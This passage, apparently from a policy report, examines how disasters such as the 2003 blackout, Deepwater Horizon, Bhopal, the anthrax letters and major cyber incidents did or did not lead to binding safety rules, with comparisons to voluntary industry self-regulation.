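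The bill failed because of provisions unrelated to reliability. It included $13 billion in tax breaks for oil, gas and coal, a doubling of the ethanol requirement for petrol, and loan guarantees for an Alaskan gas pipeline, as CBS News' *Energy Bill Runs Out Of Gas* reported. The provision that most hurt its chances would have protected makers of the petrol additive MTBE from lawsuits over polluted groundwater. In 2004 Senator Maria Cantwell and others tried to pass the reliability provisions separately, but backers of the larger bill were reluctant to give up one of its most popular parts. Negotiators dropped the MTBE protection in July 2005, and Bush signed the Energy Policy Act on 8 August.

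It is therefore unclear how much the blackout contributed. The provision had wide support before August 2003 and was already in a bill that had passed one chamber, so it might have become law around 2005 anyway. But similar provisions had failed in three Congresses before the blackout, and after it no serious politician could defend leaving the rules voluntary. The blackout most likely made the reliability section almost impossible to remove from whatever energy bill eventually passed. It was not enough to get the rest of the bill passed.

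Officials used the delay fairly well. In April 2004, FERC announced that it would treat compliance with NERC's rules as part of the "good utility practice" that its existing tariffs required. This helped, but it did not reach most publicly owned utilities. NERC also rewrote its old policies as clearer standards, so the new enforcement system had standards to enforce. These took effect as voluntary rules in April 2005, four months before the law.

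### How section 215 works

The 2005 act added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. It required FERC to certify one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards for all users, owners and operators of the bulk power system, meaning the power plants and high-voltage lines but not the local wires that run to homes. FERC chose NERC in July 2006.

In March 2007, FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had submitted, in a decision called Order 693. It withheld approval from the other 24 until NERC supplied more information. It also asked for changes to 56 of the approved standards but let them take effect in the meantime. Binding rules would have taken longer if FERC had insisted on a finished rulebook first. The 83 standards became enforceable on 18 June 2007, 46 months after the blackout.

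A drafting team made up largely of people from the industry writes each new standard. The team publishes a draft for comment and then puts it to a ballot of industry participants, whose votes NERC weights by sector so that the largest group cannot outvote the rest. A draft needs a two-thirds majority to pass, after which NERC's board adopts it and sends it to FERC. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, and it can approve the standard or send it back but cannot edit the text.

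In 2010 FERC objected that companies could vote down a standard it had ordered, and NERC changed its procedures so that its board could act when a ballot failed. So the industry still has considerable influence over the content of rules but is much less able to block them.

NERC and FERC divide enforcement in a similar way. NERC, or a regional body working for it, investigates and proposes a fine, and the company can ask FERC to review it. FERC can also open a case of its own. Fines can reach $1 million a day for each violation, according to the law firm Akin Gump, which counts 5,115 confirmed violations that NERC processed between June 2007 and the end of 2012. Many were minor, and NERC set up a quicker process for those, but some led to large penalties. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million in 2009 over a blackout the previous year, whereas FirstEnergy had paid no reliability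 fine for the much larger 2003 blackout.

It is hard to judge whether these changes have made blackouts less likely. The same region has not had a blackout on the scale of August 2003 since, but two decades without one are weak evidence, because 38 years passed between the 1965 and 2003 blackouts while the industry had only voluntary rules. Later events do make it possible to measure how quickly the system produces a new rule after a new kind of shock.

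### A rifle attack and a rule in 29 months

Early on 16 April 2013, attackers cut fibre-optic cables near the Metcalf substation outside San Jose, California, and fired more than 100 rifle rounds into it. They caused about $15 million of damage, including to 17 large transformers. Grid operators rerouted power and avoided a major outage. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers.

For most of a year regulators did little to write new rules, although officials briefed utilities privately. In February 2014 the Wall Street Journal published a long account of the attack. In it, Jon Wellinghoff, who had recently stepped down as FERC's chairman, called the attack the most significant act of domestic terrorism involving the American grid. Four senators wrote to FERC and NERC that week to ask whether voluntary measures were enough. On 7 March FERC ordered NERC to propose a physical security standard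 within 90 days. NERC's members drafted the standard, voted for it and submitted it after 77 days.

FERC approved the standard, known as CIP-014, in November 2014, and it became enforceable on 1 October 2015. Set against the blackout, the stages look like this:

| Stage | 2003 blackout | Metcalf attack |
|---|---|---|
| From the event to a legal command to act | 24 months (Congress passes section 215) | 11 months (FERC orders a standard) |
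| From that command to approved standards | 19 months | 8 months |
| From approval to enforcement | 3 months | 10 months |
| Total | 46 months | 29 months |

The comparison slightly favors the newer system, since the blackout required a whole set of standards and Metcalf only one. But no new law was needed after Metcalf, and once FERC decided to act, industry and regulator agreed on a text in just over eight months. The final stage took longer because owners needed time to study their own networks before the rule applied.

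CIP-014 was developed quickly partly because it required less of owners. They must identify substations whose loss could cause a cascading failure, have that list independently checked, assess the threats and write a security plan. The standard does not prescribe walls, cameras or guards. FERC proposed letting government officials add substations to a company's list but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

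The standard also covers relatively few sites. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut power to about 45,000 customers. This harmed the public much more than the Metcalf attack did, but losing substations like these would not bring down the wider grid. Within two weeks, FERC asked NERC whether the standard should cover more sites. NERC replied in April 2023 that the evidence did not justify widening the criteria.

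### Frozen power plants and ten years of advice

NERC and FERC had the same powers in February 2011, when severe cold shut down power plants across Texas and the Southwest. More than 4 million customers lost electricity at some point over several days. Staff from both organisations investigated, and that August they published detailed advice on insulating pipes, heating exposed instruments and preparing crews for winter.

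They also found that much of this was already known. After a similar freeze in 1989, Texas regulators had recommended better winter protection, but the recommendations were voluntary. Companies let the work lapse, and many of the plants that had failed in 1989 failed again in 2011. After the 2011 findings, NERC issued another voluntary guideline. The Texas legislature ordered a report on how well plants were prepared but didn't require owners to protect them.

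Another cold spell strained the grid in the south-central states in January 2018, and in 2019 investigators recommended a mandatory standard. NERC was drafting one when a far worse storm struck in February 2021. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for days, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Operators later said the Texas grid had come within minutes of a collapse that could have taken weeks to repair. Federal investigators found that 81 percent of the freezing-related failures at generating units happened at temperatures the owners had said the units could withstand.

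Texas's main grid is largely separate from the rest of the country, which puts its electricity prices mostly beyond federal reach. Section 215 still applies to reliability in Texas, as it does elsewhere in the continental United States, so FERC could have ordered a winter standard in 2011.

After the 2021 storm, FERC approved NERC's first cold-weather requirements in August 2021. They became enforceable in April 2023, 26 months after the storm and more than 12 years after the 2011 freeze. They mainly required plans and training. Stricter rules on what a plant must withstand followed in October 2024. Texas moved faster on its own. Its legislature required winter protection in a law signed in June 2021, and the state's utility regulator adopted a first rule that October, eight months after the storm.

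The Metcalf rifle attack produced a rule much sooner than the 2011 freeze did because FERC used its power to order a standard in 2014. It had the same legal powers in 2011 but did not order one. The size of the harm does not explain the difference, since the attack caused no major blackout while the freeze cut power to millions.

There are a few plausible reasons. The Metcalf attack raised the possibility of an enemy who might come back with a better plan, and it reached FERC through a front-page story and a letter from senators. The freeze looked like bad luck with the weather, and people in Texas could expect several mild winters before the next one. Cost probably mattered as well. Most owners of transmission substations can recover security spending through regulated prices. The owner of a Texas power plant earns money mainly by selling electricity in a competitive market, and has no assurance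 of recovering the cost of insulation that the plant may need once in ten years. The Energy Department's advisers had identified this incentive in 1997 as the reason voluntary standards would stop working.

Two cases are too few to support a general conclusion, particularly when the rules were so different. Requiring owners to write security plans for a small number of substations is easier than deciding how much cold a thousand power plants must withstand. But the delay after 2011 was too long for engineering difficulty to explain. NERC didn't begin drafting a mandatory winter standard until after the 2019 recommendation, and then finished its first version within about two years.

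Section 215 also doesn't cover the natural gas supply, which was part of the system that failed in 2021. Fuel problems, mostly with natural gas, accounted for nearly a third of the generating failures, as wells and processing equipment froze and some gas facilities lost power. NERC can tell a power plant to prepare for winter, but it has no authority over the gas company that supplies the plant, and Congress has not created an equivalent body for gas.

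## What Deepwater Horizon changed in offshore drilling, and what stayed voluntary

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of April 2010, the federal government made safety management systems compulsory for every company producing oil or gas in federal waters. The oil industry also founded its own safety body, the Center for Offshore Safety, which is much weaker than the government's rule, though people often describe the two as one reform. The Center is voluntary and sits inside the industry's main lobbying organisation. It has much less power over its members than INPO, the nuclear operators' institute that a presidential commission urged oil companies to imitate.

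### A safety standard the industry wrote for itself

Before 2010 the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, lobbied in Washington and wrote technical standards for drilling and production. Government regulations referred to 80 of these standards, according to API's *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (2011). An industry standard becomes compulsory when a rule cites it, so API was in effect writing part of the law.

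The Minerals Management Service (MMS), an Interior Department agency, leased out the seabed, collected the revenue and regulated safety. A 1978 law required it to promote "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore oil while also protecting workers and the environment. The Oil Spill Commission, which President Barack Obama appointed a month after the explosion, concluded that demand for revenue and pressure from companies often pushed MMS towards development. MMS's budget for leasing and regulation stayed flat or shrank over twenty years while deepwater production boomed.

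In late 1991 API asked MMS to hold off regulating so that API could write its own safety standard. MMS agreed and spent the next two years helping API's committee, according to the commission's report, as quoted in Oil Change International's *API Is Compromised Says Deepwater Report*. In May 1993 API published the standard as Recommended Practice 75 (RP 75), which set out how to run a safety and environmental management system (SEMS). A SEMS requires a company to analyse its hazards, write operating procedures, train its staff, maintain its machinery and investigate incidents. It does not specify equipment. The first edition of RP 75 did not cover drilling rigs.

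RP 75 was voluntary, and many companies never fully adopted it. MMS tried under several administrations to make such systems compulsory, and API led the opposition. MMS gave notice in 2006 that it was considering a rule and proposed one in June 2009, ten months before the explosion, according to BOEMRE's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010). (MMS was renamed BOEMRE in June 2010.) Companies also defeated a plan to collect more data on accidents and near misses, after the White House budget office accepted their complaints about the cost.

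Many of the same companies already worked under mandatory safety management rules in the North Sea and Canada. The Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual* reports that from 2004 to 2009 the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones. Regulation may explain only part of that gap, but the gap makes it hard to blame the deaths on the inherent dangers of offshore drilling.

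API's double role also affected the content of its standards. Industry officials told the commission that API's safety standards had increasingly become a "lowest common denominator" that almost any operator could meet. MMS based its own regulations on those standards, so their weaknesses carried over into federal rules.

### The blowout at the Macondo well

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the Macondo well, 49 miles off Louisiana, and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon rig. Eleven workers died, and more than four million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico. BP operated the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement meant to seal the well.

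The crew had tested the seal by lowering the pressure inside the well to see whether anything leaked in. Nobody could explain the troubling results, but the crew carried on without further checks. MMS had no regulation on how to do this test, and no meaningful ones on cementing. The commission listed nine decisions that had increased the risk. Each had a safer alternative, and at least seven saved time.

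The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed designed to close off a well in an emergency, was the last safeguard, and it failed. Investigators for the National Academies, which advise the American government on science and engineering, found that industry and government had both wrongly trusted the device to be fail-safe, although earlier reports had documented its weaknesses.

A compulsory safety and environmental management system (SEMS) alone probably would not have prevented the disaster, because a company can have the required system on paper and still neglect its equipment. In 2003 a gas line ruptured on a BP platform in the North Sea, where Britain already required companies to manage safety in this way, and BP admitted breaking the law by letting pipes corrode.

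### What the government made compulsory

The renamed agency published the Workplace Safety Rule on 15 October 2010, less than six months after the explosion. It made RP 75 compulsory for all oil and gas operations in federal waters. The rule required operators to have their systems audited after two years and then every three years, according to BSEE's *SEMS Fact Sheet*.

The offshore rule came much sooner after its disaster than the grid's standards had, partly because MMS had already drafted it and partly because the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act already gave the Interior Department authority to regulate drilling. The disaster mainly removed political resistance to a proposal that officials had been working on for years.

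In October 2011 the department split leasing and safety between separate agencies. The safety agency, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), published a second rule, SEMS II, in April 2013. It added elements to the required system and made companies use independent outside auditors.

In 2012 a National Academies committee recommended that companies use trained employees from outside the facility being audited, because managers would be more likely to accept the findings as their own. BSEE instead chose auditors from outside the company, probably because the public would trust them more.

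Britain's system, called the safety case, is stricter. A company must describe in detail how it will control the hazards of a particular operation, and the regulator reviews that description before work can begin. The commission recommended something similar for the United States, and a senior Shell executive supported this, but BSEE did not adopt it. SEMS auditors check whether a company has the required system and follows it. The Chemical Safety Board (2016), a federal body that investigates industrial accidents, criticised SEMS for encouraging "a compliance-based mentality". It wanted companies to have a duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, even after they had completed the required activities.

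Making an industry document compulsory also tied the regulations to one edition of it. API has since published a fourth edition of RP 75, but in 2022 the regulations still referred to the third, as World Oil (2022) noted. BSEE has to go through a slow formal process to adopt each update.

### The institute the commission wanted

On 11 January 2011 the commission recommended that the oil industry create a private institute to set and enforce safety standards, as the nuclear industry had done after Three Mile Island. The commission said the institute had to be separate from API and any other organisation that lobbied for the industry in order to be credible.

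The same day, API welcomed the proposal for more inspection funding but rejected the commission's suggestion that the disaster cast doubt on the whole industry. According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, API called this "a great disservice" to thousands of committed workers and was already developing its own deepwater safety programme.

API's board approved the Center for Offshore Safety in March 2011. In 2012 the Center appointed its first executive director, Charlie Williams, who had spent 40 years at Shell, according to SourceWatch's *Center for offshore safety*. The Center differs from the commission's proposal on nearly every feature that gave INPO its influence.

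| | Commission's proposal | Center for Offshore Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Separate from API and all other lobbying or trade groups | Part of API's standards and certification arm |
| Leadership | Chief executives create it, and senior industry figures sit on its board | Chief executives do not use it to lead or press their peers |
| Audits | Audits members, including their safety culture | Accredits the outside firms that do the audits |
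| Accountability | Members compare safety records every year, and audit scores go to company boards and insurers | Publishes members' combined safety figures |
| Membership | New leases require a company to join or accept expert audits, and the regulator may later make everyone join | Voluntary, and companies outside it can still drill |
| Penalties | The board devises rewards and sanctions | Leaving does not cost a company its right to operate |

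ISHN's *Petroleum industry to create Center for Offshore Safety* reports that API defended keeping the Center in-house by arguing that its standards arm had separate funding and that outside accreditation bodies regularly audited it. The Center would also rely on independent auditors. The National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023) acknowledges a practical advantage too, which was that the Center could spend its money on safety work because API already had offices and administrators.

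Critics doubted that separate accounts would be enough. Oil Change International's *Compromised API Set for Key Safety Role* pointed out that the commission had just called API's work on standards "compromised" by its lobbying. Oil Change International campaigns against the oil industry, but the commission had reached the same view after meeting many of the industry's own leaders. The commission was concerned that API regularly fought safety rules that would raise its members' costs. Even a technically excellent standards department could still answer to an organisation with an interest in keeping those costs down.

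### How the compulsory audits depend on the voluntary body

BSEE requires each operator to have an accredited outside firm audit its SEMS. The Center accredits those firms and is the only organisation the federal government recognises for this purpose. A company that chooses not to join the Center must therefore still be audited by a firm the Center has approved.

The Center has influence well beyond its membership. It publishes its guidance online for free, so non-members can use it too. In Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*, Williams said that "essentially, every SEMS audit has used our tools and methodology".

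It also leaves API involved at almost every stage. API wrote the standard that the government made compulsory, and API's Center decides which firms are qualified to check compliance. The Center also helps its members set up their systems and works with them on their audits, according to the American Petroleum Institute's *A System that Decides in Favor of Safety* (2014). An auditor who wanted to be much tougher than the industry liked would therefore depend on an industry body for permission to work, though this doesn't show that the audits are lax.

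BSEE is the main check on the private audits. It can carry out its own audits, and the 2012 National Academies committee advised it to hire qualified auditors to do so. By 2023 BSEE had only partly followed this advice and still had no group of accredited auditors of its own, which limited its ability to check the quality of the private audits.

### What the evidence shows so far

The Center's first annual safety report listed no deaths, no losses of well control and no spills of 10,000 gallons or more among its members in the Gulf in 2013, according to Breaking Energy's *Making Offshore Operations Even Safer* (2015). The figures cover only one year, though, and only companies that had chosen to join. Major blowouts are rare enough that most groups of companies will go a year without one under almost any rules.

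In 2023 the Center's members accounted for about 60 percent of production in federal waters but were a small share of the companies working there. The Center has cut its membership fee, once substantial, to a nominal amount, which has attracted some smaller producers.

A voluntary body is least likely to attract companies with little commitment to safety, and audits suggest that such companies exist. By the third round of compulsory audits, about ten years after the disaster, operators were making better use of their safety systems, but their commitment still varied widely. Operators of old wells and platforms in shallow water had twice as many deficiencies as those in deep water. Old shallow wells usually have too little pressure to cause another disaster like Deepwater Horizon, so the worst audit results did not necessarily come from where a failure would do the most harm.

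In 2016 a National Academies committee repeated the commission's main demand. WorkBoat's *Offshore safety culture reform must go further* reported that the committee called for an organisation "with no advocacy role" and suggested making the Center independent of API, with membership compulsory for everyone working offshore. Williams replied that the Center was already working in the areas the committee had identified. Seven years later the National Academies found that the Center was still not fully independent and membership was optional.

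The 2023 review was more positive about technical changes. API had adopted or updated more than 250 safety standards. Engineers had needed weeks to cap the Macondo well, and companies had since set up two organisations with equipment to cap deepwater wells. BSEE accepts the organisations' services as meeting a condition for a drilling permit.

The review found little visible evidence, apart from the Center itself, that companies were working together to improve the industry's safety culture, meaning the habits and attitudes that determine whether people act on warnings. It also could not establish whether the risk of a major accident had fallen. Recorded incidents were generally few, but incident counts are a poor guide to rare disasters, and data on early warning signs did not go back far enough to show a trend. Removing more than 1,800 old shallow-water platforms probably reduced injuries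 and small spills, but companies did this for economic reasons.

BSEE now funds a confidential reporting system called SafeOCS. By July 2022 it was receiving voluntary data from companies responsible for 92 percent of offshore production, but reports from individual workers remained rare. BSEE modelled SafeOCS on an aviation system that receives about 100,000 reports a year. Offshore workers lack the legal protection that pilots and other aviation staff have when they report their own mistakes.

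### A well control rule that changes with the government

BSEE took much longer to write detailed rules for preventing blowouts. It finalized a set of drilling safety measures in August 2012 and issued the main Well Control Rule in April 2016, six years after the explosion. The 2016 rule set stricter requirements for blowout preventers and well design. It also required companies to keep a minimum safety margin while drilling and, in some circumstances, to monitor wells from shore in real time.

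In 2017 President Donald Trump ordered a review of the rule, and BSEE revised it in May 2019. By then BSEE had reportedly granted 1,700 waivers, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*. The revision let companies apply for exceptions to the standard drilling margin and the monitoring requirement. Environmental groups sued, arguing that BSEE had disregarded the expert findings behind the original rule.

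Opinions differ on how much the 2019 version weakened protection. BSEE left most of the 2016 text unchanged, and the National Academies thought the important reforms had survived. But under President Joe Biden, BSEE said the 2019 changes had "weakened certain safety provisions". In August 2023 it reversed some of them and required that a blowout preventer always be able to seal a well against the highest pressure the operator expects at the surface.

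In February 2026, with Trump back in office, BSEE proposed to loosen the rule again. Companies would have 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a failed blowout preventer. They would also keep records of their outside experts' qualifications instead of sending them to BSEE. These changes are small. BSEE estimated in the Federal Register (2026) that they would save the whole industry about $434,000 over ten years.

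In 2016, BSEE similarly required outside experts to verify that important safety equipment used in production would work in the most extreme conditions it might face. It dropped that requirement in a 2018 rule, which the Federal Register's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2018) presents as part of a policy of "energy dominance".

Whether these changes tightened or loosened the rules has depended on who was president, but their range has been fairly narrow. No administration has returned to the rules of early 2010, and the SEMS requirement has survived three changes of president. To rewrite a regulation, the government must consult the public and publish a justification, and opponents can challenge the result in court. This process protects a rule from sudden repeal, but a government can still gradually make it easier to meet.

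### What Congress did not pass

The commission wanted Congress to establish an independent safety agency within the Interior Department. Its director would be technically qualified and serve a fixed term of five or six years, which would give the agency some protection from political pressure. The commission advised the government to reorganise MMS as far as it could on its own, then ask Congress to make the change permanent. The department split MMS, but Congress never gave the new safety agency the legal independence the commission wanted.

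On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged the leasing and safety agencies into a new Marine Minerals Administration. He could do this with just an order because an earlier secretary had separated them by order. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* argues that the two agencies duplicated each other's management and that companies' operational failures, rather than the structure of MMS, were the main causes of the disaster. Revenue collection remains separate, and the SEMS and well control rules remain in force.

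The department's view of the causes has some support. The National Academies found no compelling evidence that MMS or BSEE had acted inappropriately in overseeing the industry, despite the apparent conflict of interest. But the commission had described a general tendency to defer to companies, which can weaken regulation even when no one behaves improperly. Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that former investigators warned the merger could harm safety oversight.

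Congress also did not adopt the commission's plan to fund regulators from the industry's lease payments, which would have made the regulators' budgets less dependent on yearly political decisions. However, it gave BSEE more money, including enough to nearly double the number of inspectors in the Gulf.

Congress also did not strengthen legal protection for offshore workers who report dangers. A few weeks before the explosion, Transocean commissioned a survey of its crews, including the Deepwater Horizon's. About 46 percent of those surveyed thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions. BSEE says it cannot extend whistleblower protection without a new law.

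### Why the rule came out stronger than the institute

Oil companies had some of the same reasons to police one another as nuclear operators had in 1979. After the explosion the government stopped all deepwater drilling, including on rigs unconnected to BP, so careful companies lost money because of someone else's mistakes.

Acting on that shared interest was harder offshore. The industry includes global oil companies, small producers, rig owners and specialist contractors, and competing associations represent them. The 2023 review also found that companies were reluctant to share safety information because they feared lawsuits. INPO had fewer members to persuade and an insurer that rewarded them for cooperating. The commission hoped insurers would do the same offshore. ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reports that it also wanted a much higher limit on companies' liability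 for accidents, which was then $75 million. A higher limit would probably have made insurers more interested in how safely their customers drilled.

The timing may also have mattered. Utility executives planned INPO while they were waiting to learn what Washington would do to them. API's board approved the Center five months after the government published the Workplace Safety Rule, when companies already knew the main new obligation and found it acceptable. A strong institute could no longer help them avoid that rule, and the rule soon gave a weak one a secure role accrediting auditors. A disaster can therefore produce both a binding rule and a weak industry body, and the rule may help keep the body weak.

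## Why some disasters produce binding rules and others do not

Three Mile Island, the 2003 blackout and Deepwater Horizon appear in accounts of regulation because rules followed them, so they are poor evidence of how often disasters lead to rules. Any feature they share may be just as common among disasters that changed little.

For example, each of the three disasters had a prominent official inquiry, which may have helped produce the rules, but an inquiry is not always enough. A House committee investigated the 2017 theft of personal data from the credit bureau Equifax and called it "entirely preventable", yet Congress passed no general law on data security. Working out what made the difference requires comparing the three with disasters that ended differently.

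### Bhopal and a code without penalties

In December 1984, about 40 tons of toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. According to Scientific American's *26 Years after Bhopal*, the leak killed 2,259 people immediately and caused illness and early death for tens of thousands more. In August 1985, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia sent more than 100 people to hospital, which made it harder for Americans to treat Bhopal as a foreign problem.

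Congress responded to Bhopal with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which ChemLinked's *Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA)* dates to 17 October 1986, 22 months after the disaster. EPA's *What is EPCRA?* says Bhopal triggered the concerns behind the act. The act required companies to tell local officials which hazardous chemicals they held and to report their toxic releases every year, but it did not set safety rules for running their plants.

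Rules on that took much longer. In 1990, after an explosion at a Texas plastics plant killed 23 workers, Congress ordered two federal agencies to write them. The workplace safety agency finished in 1992 and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1996. The Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Role in Emergency Planning and Notification at Chemical Facilities* explains that the EPA's rule makes companies assess their hazards, including the worst possible release, and plan how to prevent and respond to a release.

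Meanwhile the chemical industry wrote its own code. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 percent, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. Members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association ratified the code, called Responsible Care, in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. It contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets, so a company that had to show "ongoing reduction" of its waste could start by using less office paper.

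In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for failing to comply. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

The test relied on the release reports that the 1986 act had made compulsory. King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release, and measured how far each plant's releases were above or below that figure. They compared how quickly members and non-members improved from one year to the next.

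The companies that joined tended to be bigger and better known than the rest, and to pollute more than others in their branch of the industry. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, though that comparison relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The safest conclusion is that the programme showed no sign of reducing pollution. Releases across the whole industry fell by nearly half, but the decline sped up after 1990 only among non-members.

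King and Lenox suspect that some companies with poor records joined to share the programme's good name without doing the work, since outsiders couldn't easily tell. They contrast the programme with INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, which was backed by a federal regulator. Another possible explanation is that members reported their pollution more carefully than non-members, and so looked dirtier than they were.

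The programme may have done better on accidents than on pollution. Later estimates for 1988 to 2001 suggest that members' plants released about 16 percent more pollution, adjusted for toxicity, than comparable plants, but had between 0.7 and 3 fewer accidents per 100 plants each year. One plausible reason is that an explosion costs the plant's owner a great deal, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A code without penalties can still help companies do what is already in their interest.

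In 2005 the association now called the American Chemistry Council started requiring outside certification for Responsible Care, which it describes as "third-party audited". The industry thus took about 20 years after Bhopal to go from a pledge to an audited code. King says in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in improving the programme.

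### The anthrax letters and mail-order DNA

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed envelopes of powdered anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI did not name a culprit until 2008, when it identified Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory who had died before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academies committee later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax had come from.

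Congress tightened the rules on dangerous pathogens long before anyone knew who had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Under a 1996 law, laboratories had to register before shipping certain pathogens, but they could keep them without telling the government. In October 2001 Congress banned certain groups of people from possessing these pathogens. In June 2002, nine months after the first letters, it required every laboratory that held them to register and everyone with access to pass a federal background check. Detailed rules followed that December, and violators could go to prison.

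This is probably the closest precedent for an AI misuse disaster, because somebody deliberately turned a product of legitimate research into a weapon. It shows that lawmakers do not always need to know who the attacker was before they regulate. They knew which material the attacker had used and that only a limited number of laboratories kept it, so they could regulate the laboratories.

The new law controlled stocks of pathogens much more tightly than the means of making them. In 2002 scientists announced that they had built a poliovirus from mail-order DNA. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps. In the mid-2000s private developers wrote software that DNA suppliers could use to check orders for dangerous sequences. The government issued guidance in 2010, but only as voluntary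 "best practice".

Screening is no longer entirely voluntary. In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal grants to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screened their orders. The first stage was due to start on 26 April 2025, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Nine days after that date, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days.

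They published the replacement on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late, and it takes full effect in October 2027. Suppliers to federally funded researchers will have to check every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, using software that a federal agency has tested. A researcher who buys from any other supplier can lose funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the policy does not apply to privately funded buyers. These buyers carry out roughly a quarter of American research on human pathogens. Bills that would cover the whole market are still pending in both chambers of Congress.

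Nucleic acid suppliers are among the supporters of a screening law. Companies that screen have had to compete with companies that save money by not screening, and AI developers face the same problem when they withhold a model. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, list industry support and bipartisan concern about national security among the main reasons the issue has gained momentum. An American law would still leave a large gap abroad. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify.

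### Why two huge cyber incidents changed so little

On 12 May 2017, ransomware called WannaCry began encrypting files on computers and demanding payment to unlock them. Within a day it infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries. It disrupted more than a third of the hospital and other care organisations in England's National Health Service and cost the service £92 million. Chatham House, a London policy institute, puts the worldwide cost at about $8 billion. A researcher stopped the spread on the first evening by registering a web address that the program was checking.

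WannaCry spread using a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had built. A month earlier, an unidentified group that had obtained the tool published it online, and nobody could take it back after that. Microsoft had released a fix in March for the flaw the tool exploited, but many organisations had not installed it.

It was therefore unclear who a new rule should apply to. The attackers were already breaking the law, and the American government later blamed North Korea. A law could have targeted the agency that kept the flaw secret, the company that wrote the software or the thousands of organisations that had not updated it. Within days, members of Congress introduced a bill to regulate how agencies decide whether to disclose flaws, but it failed, and the White House published its own procedures instead.

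After the WannaCry attack, Britain centralised its response to cyber emergencies. It also introduced security rules for essential services in May 2018, but a European directive adopted in 2016, before the attack, already required them. Similar coincidences of timing probably make other disasters look more influential than they were.

Equifax would seem a much easier case for binding rules. In September 2017 the company disclosed that attackers had stolen the personal details of about 147 million Americans. The attackers used a flaw for which a fix had been available for months. The cause was clear, the company was well known, and a few credit bureaus dominated the business. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay up to $700 million to settle claims by regulators and consumers.

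In May 2018, Congress gave consumers the right to freeze their credit files for free. That helps people protect themselves after a theft but does not make companies guard data better. Members introduced several broader bills but disagreed about whether a federal standard should override stricter state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue. A general law would also have affected nearly every company that keeps records on customers, so opposition extended well beyond credit bureaus. New York, which already had a cybersecurity rule for banks and insurers, extended it to credit bureaus in June 2018.

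A smaller incident produced a rule much faster. In May 2021 criminals used ransomware to lock the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution and paid a $4.4 million ransom. Drivers queued for petrol across the region. Three weeks after the attack, the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline owners to report cyberattacks to the government. The agency had relied on voluntary guidelines until then, but a law passed after the September 2001 attacks had given it the power to issue orders.

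### Theories of when a disaster leads to a rule

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) offers the best-known explanation of this variation in political science. It drew on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon described three mostly separate streams. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as needing action. In the policy stream, specialists develop and debate proposals, often for years. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups.

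A disaster can make a problem urgent overnight, but passing a law also takes a workable proposal and enough political support. Kingdon called the period when all three are present a policy window. It usually closes quickly, because attention moves on or opponents regroup. People with a proposal ready, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, have to act before it closes.

Grid regulation fits this account well. The 2003 blackout gave urgency to a proposal that was already waiting, but the politics stream held up the law until 2005. After the Equifax breach, data security had the problem and too many proposals, with no agreement on any of them. Kingdon's theory is less useful for prediction. Once a law has passed, it is easy to say that the streams must have met, but nobody can reliably measure beforehand how close they are to meeting.

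In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare and harmful event that affects a particular place or group of people and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. Birkland studied how Congress and the news media reacted to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

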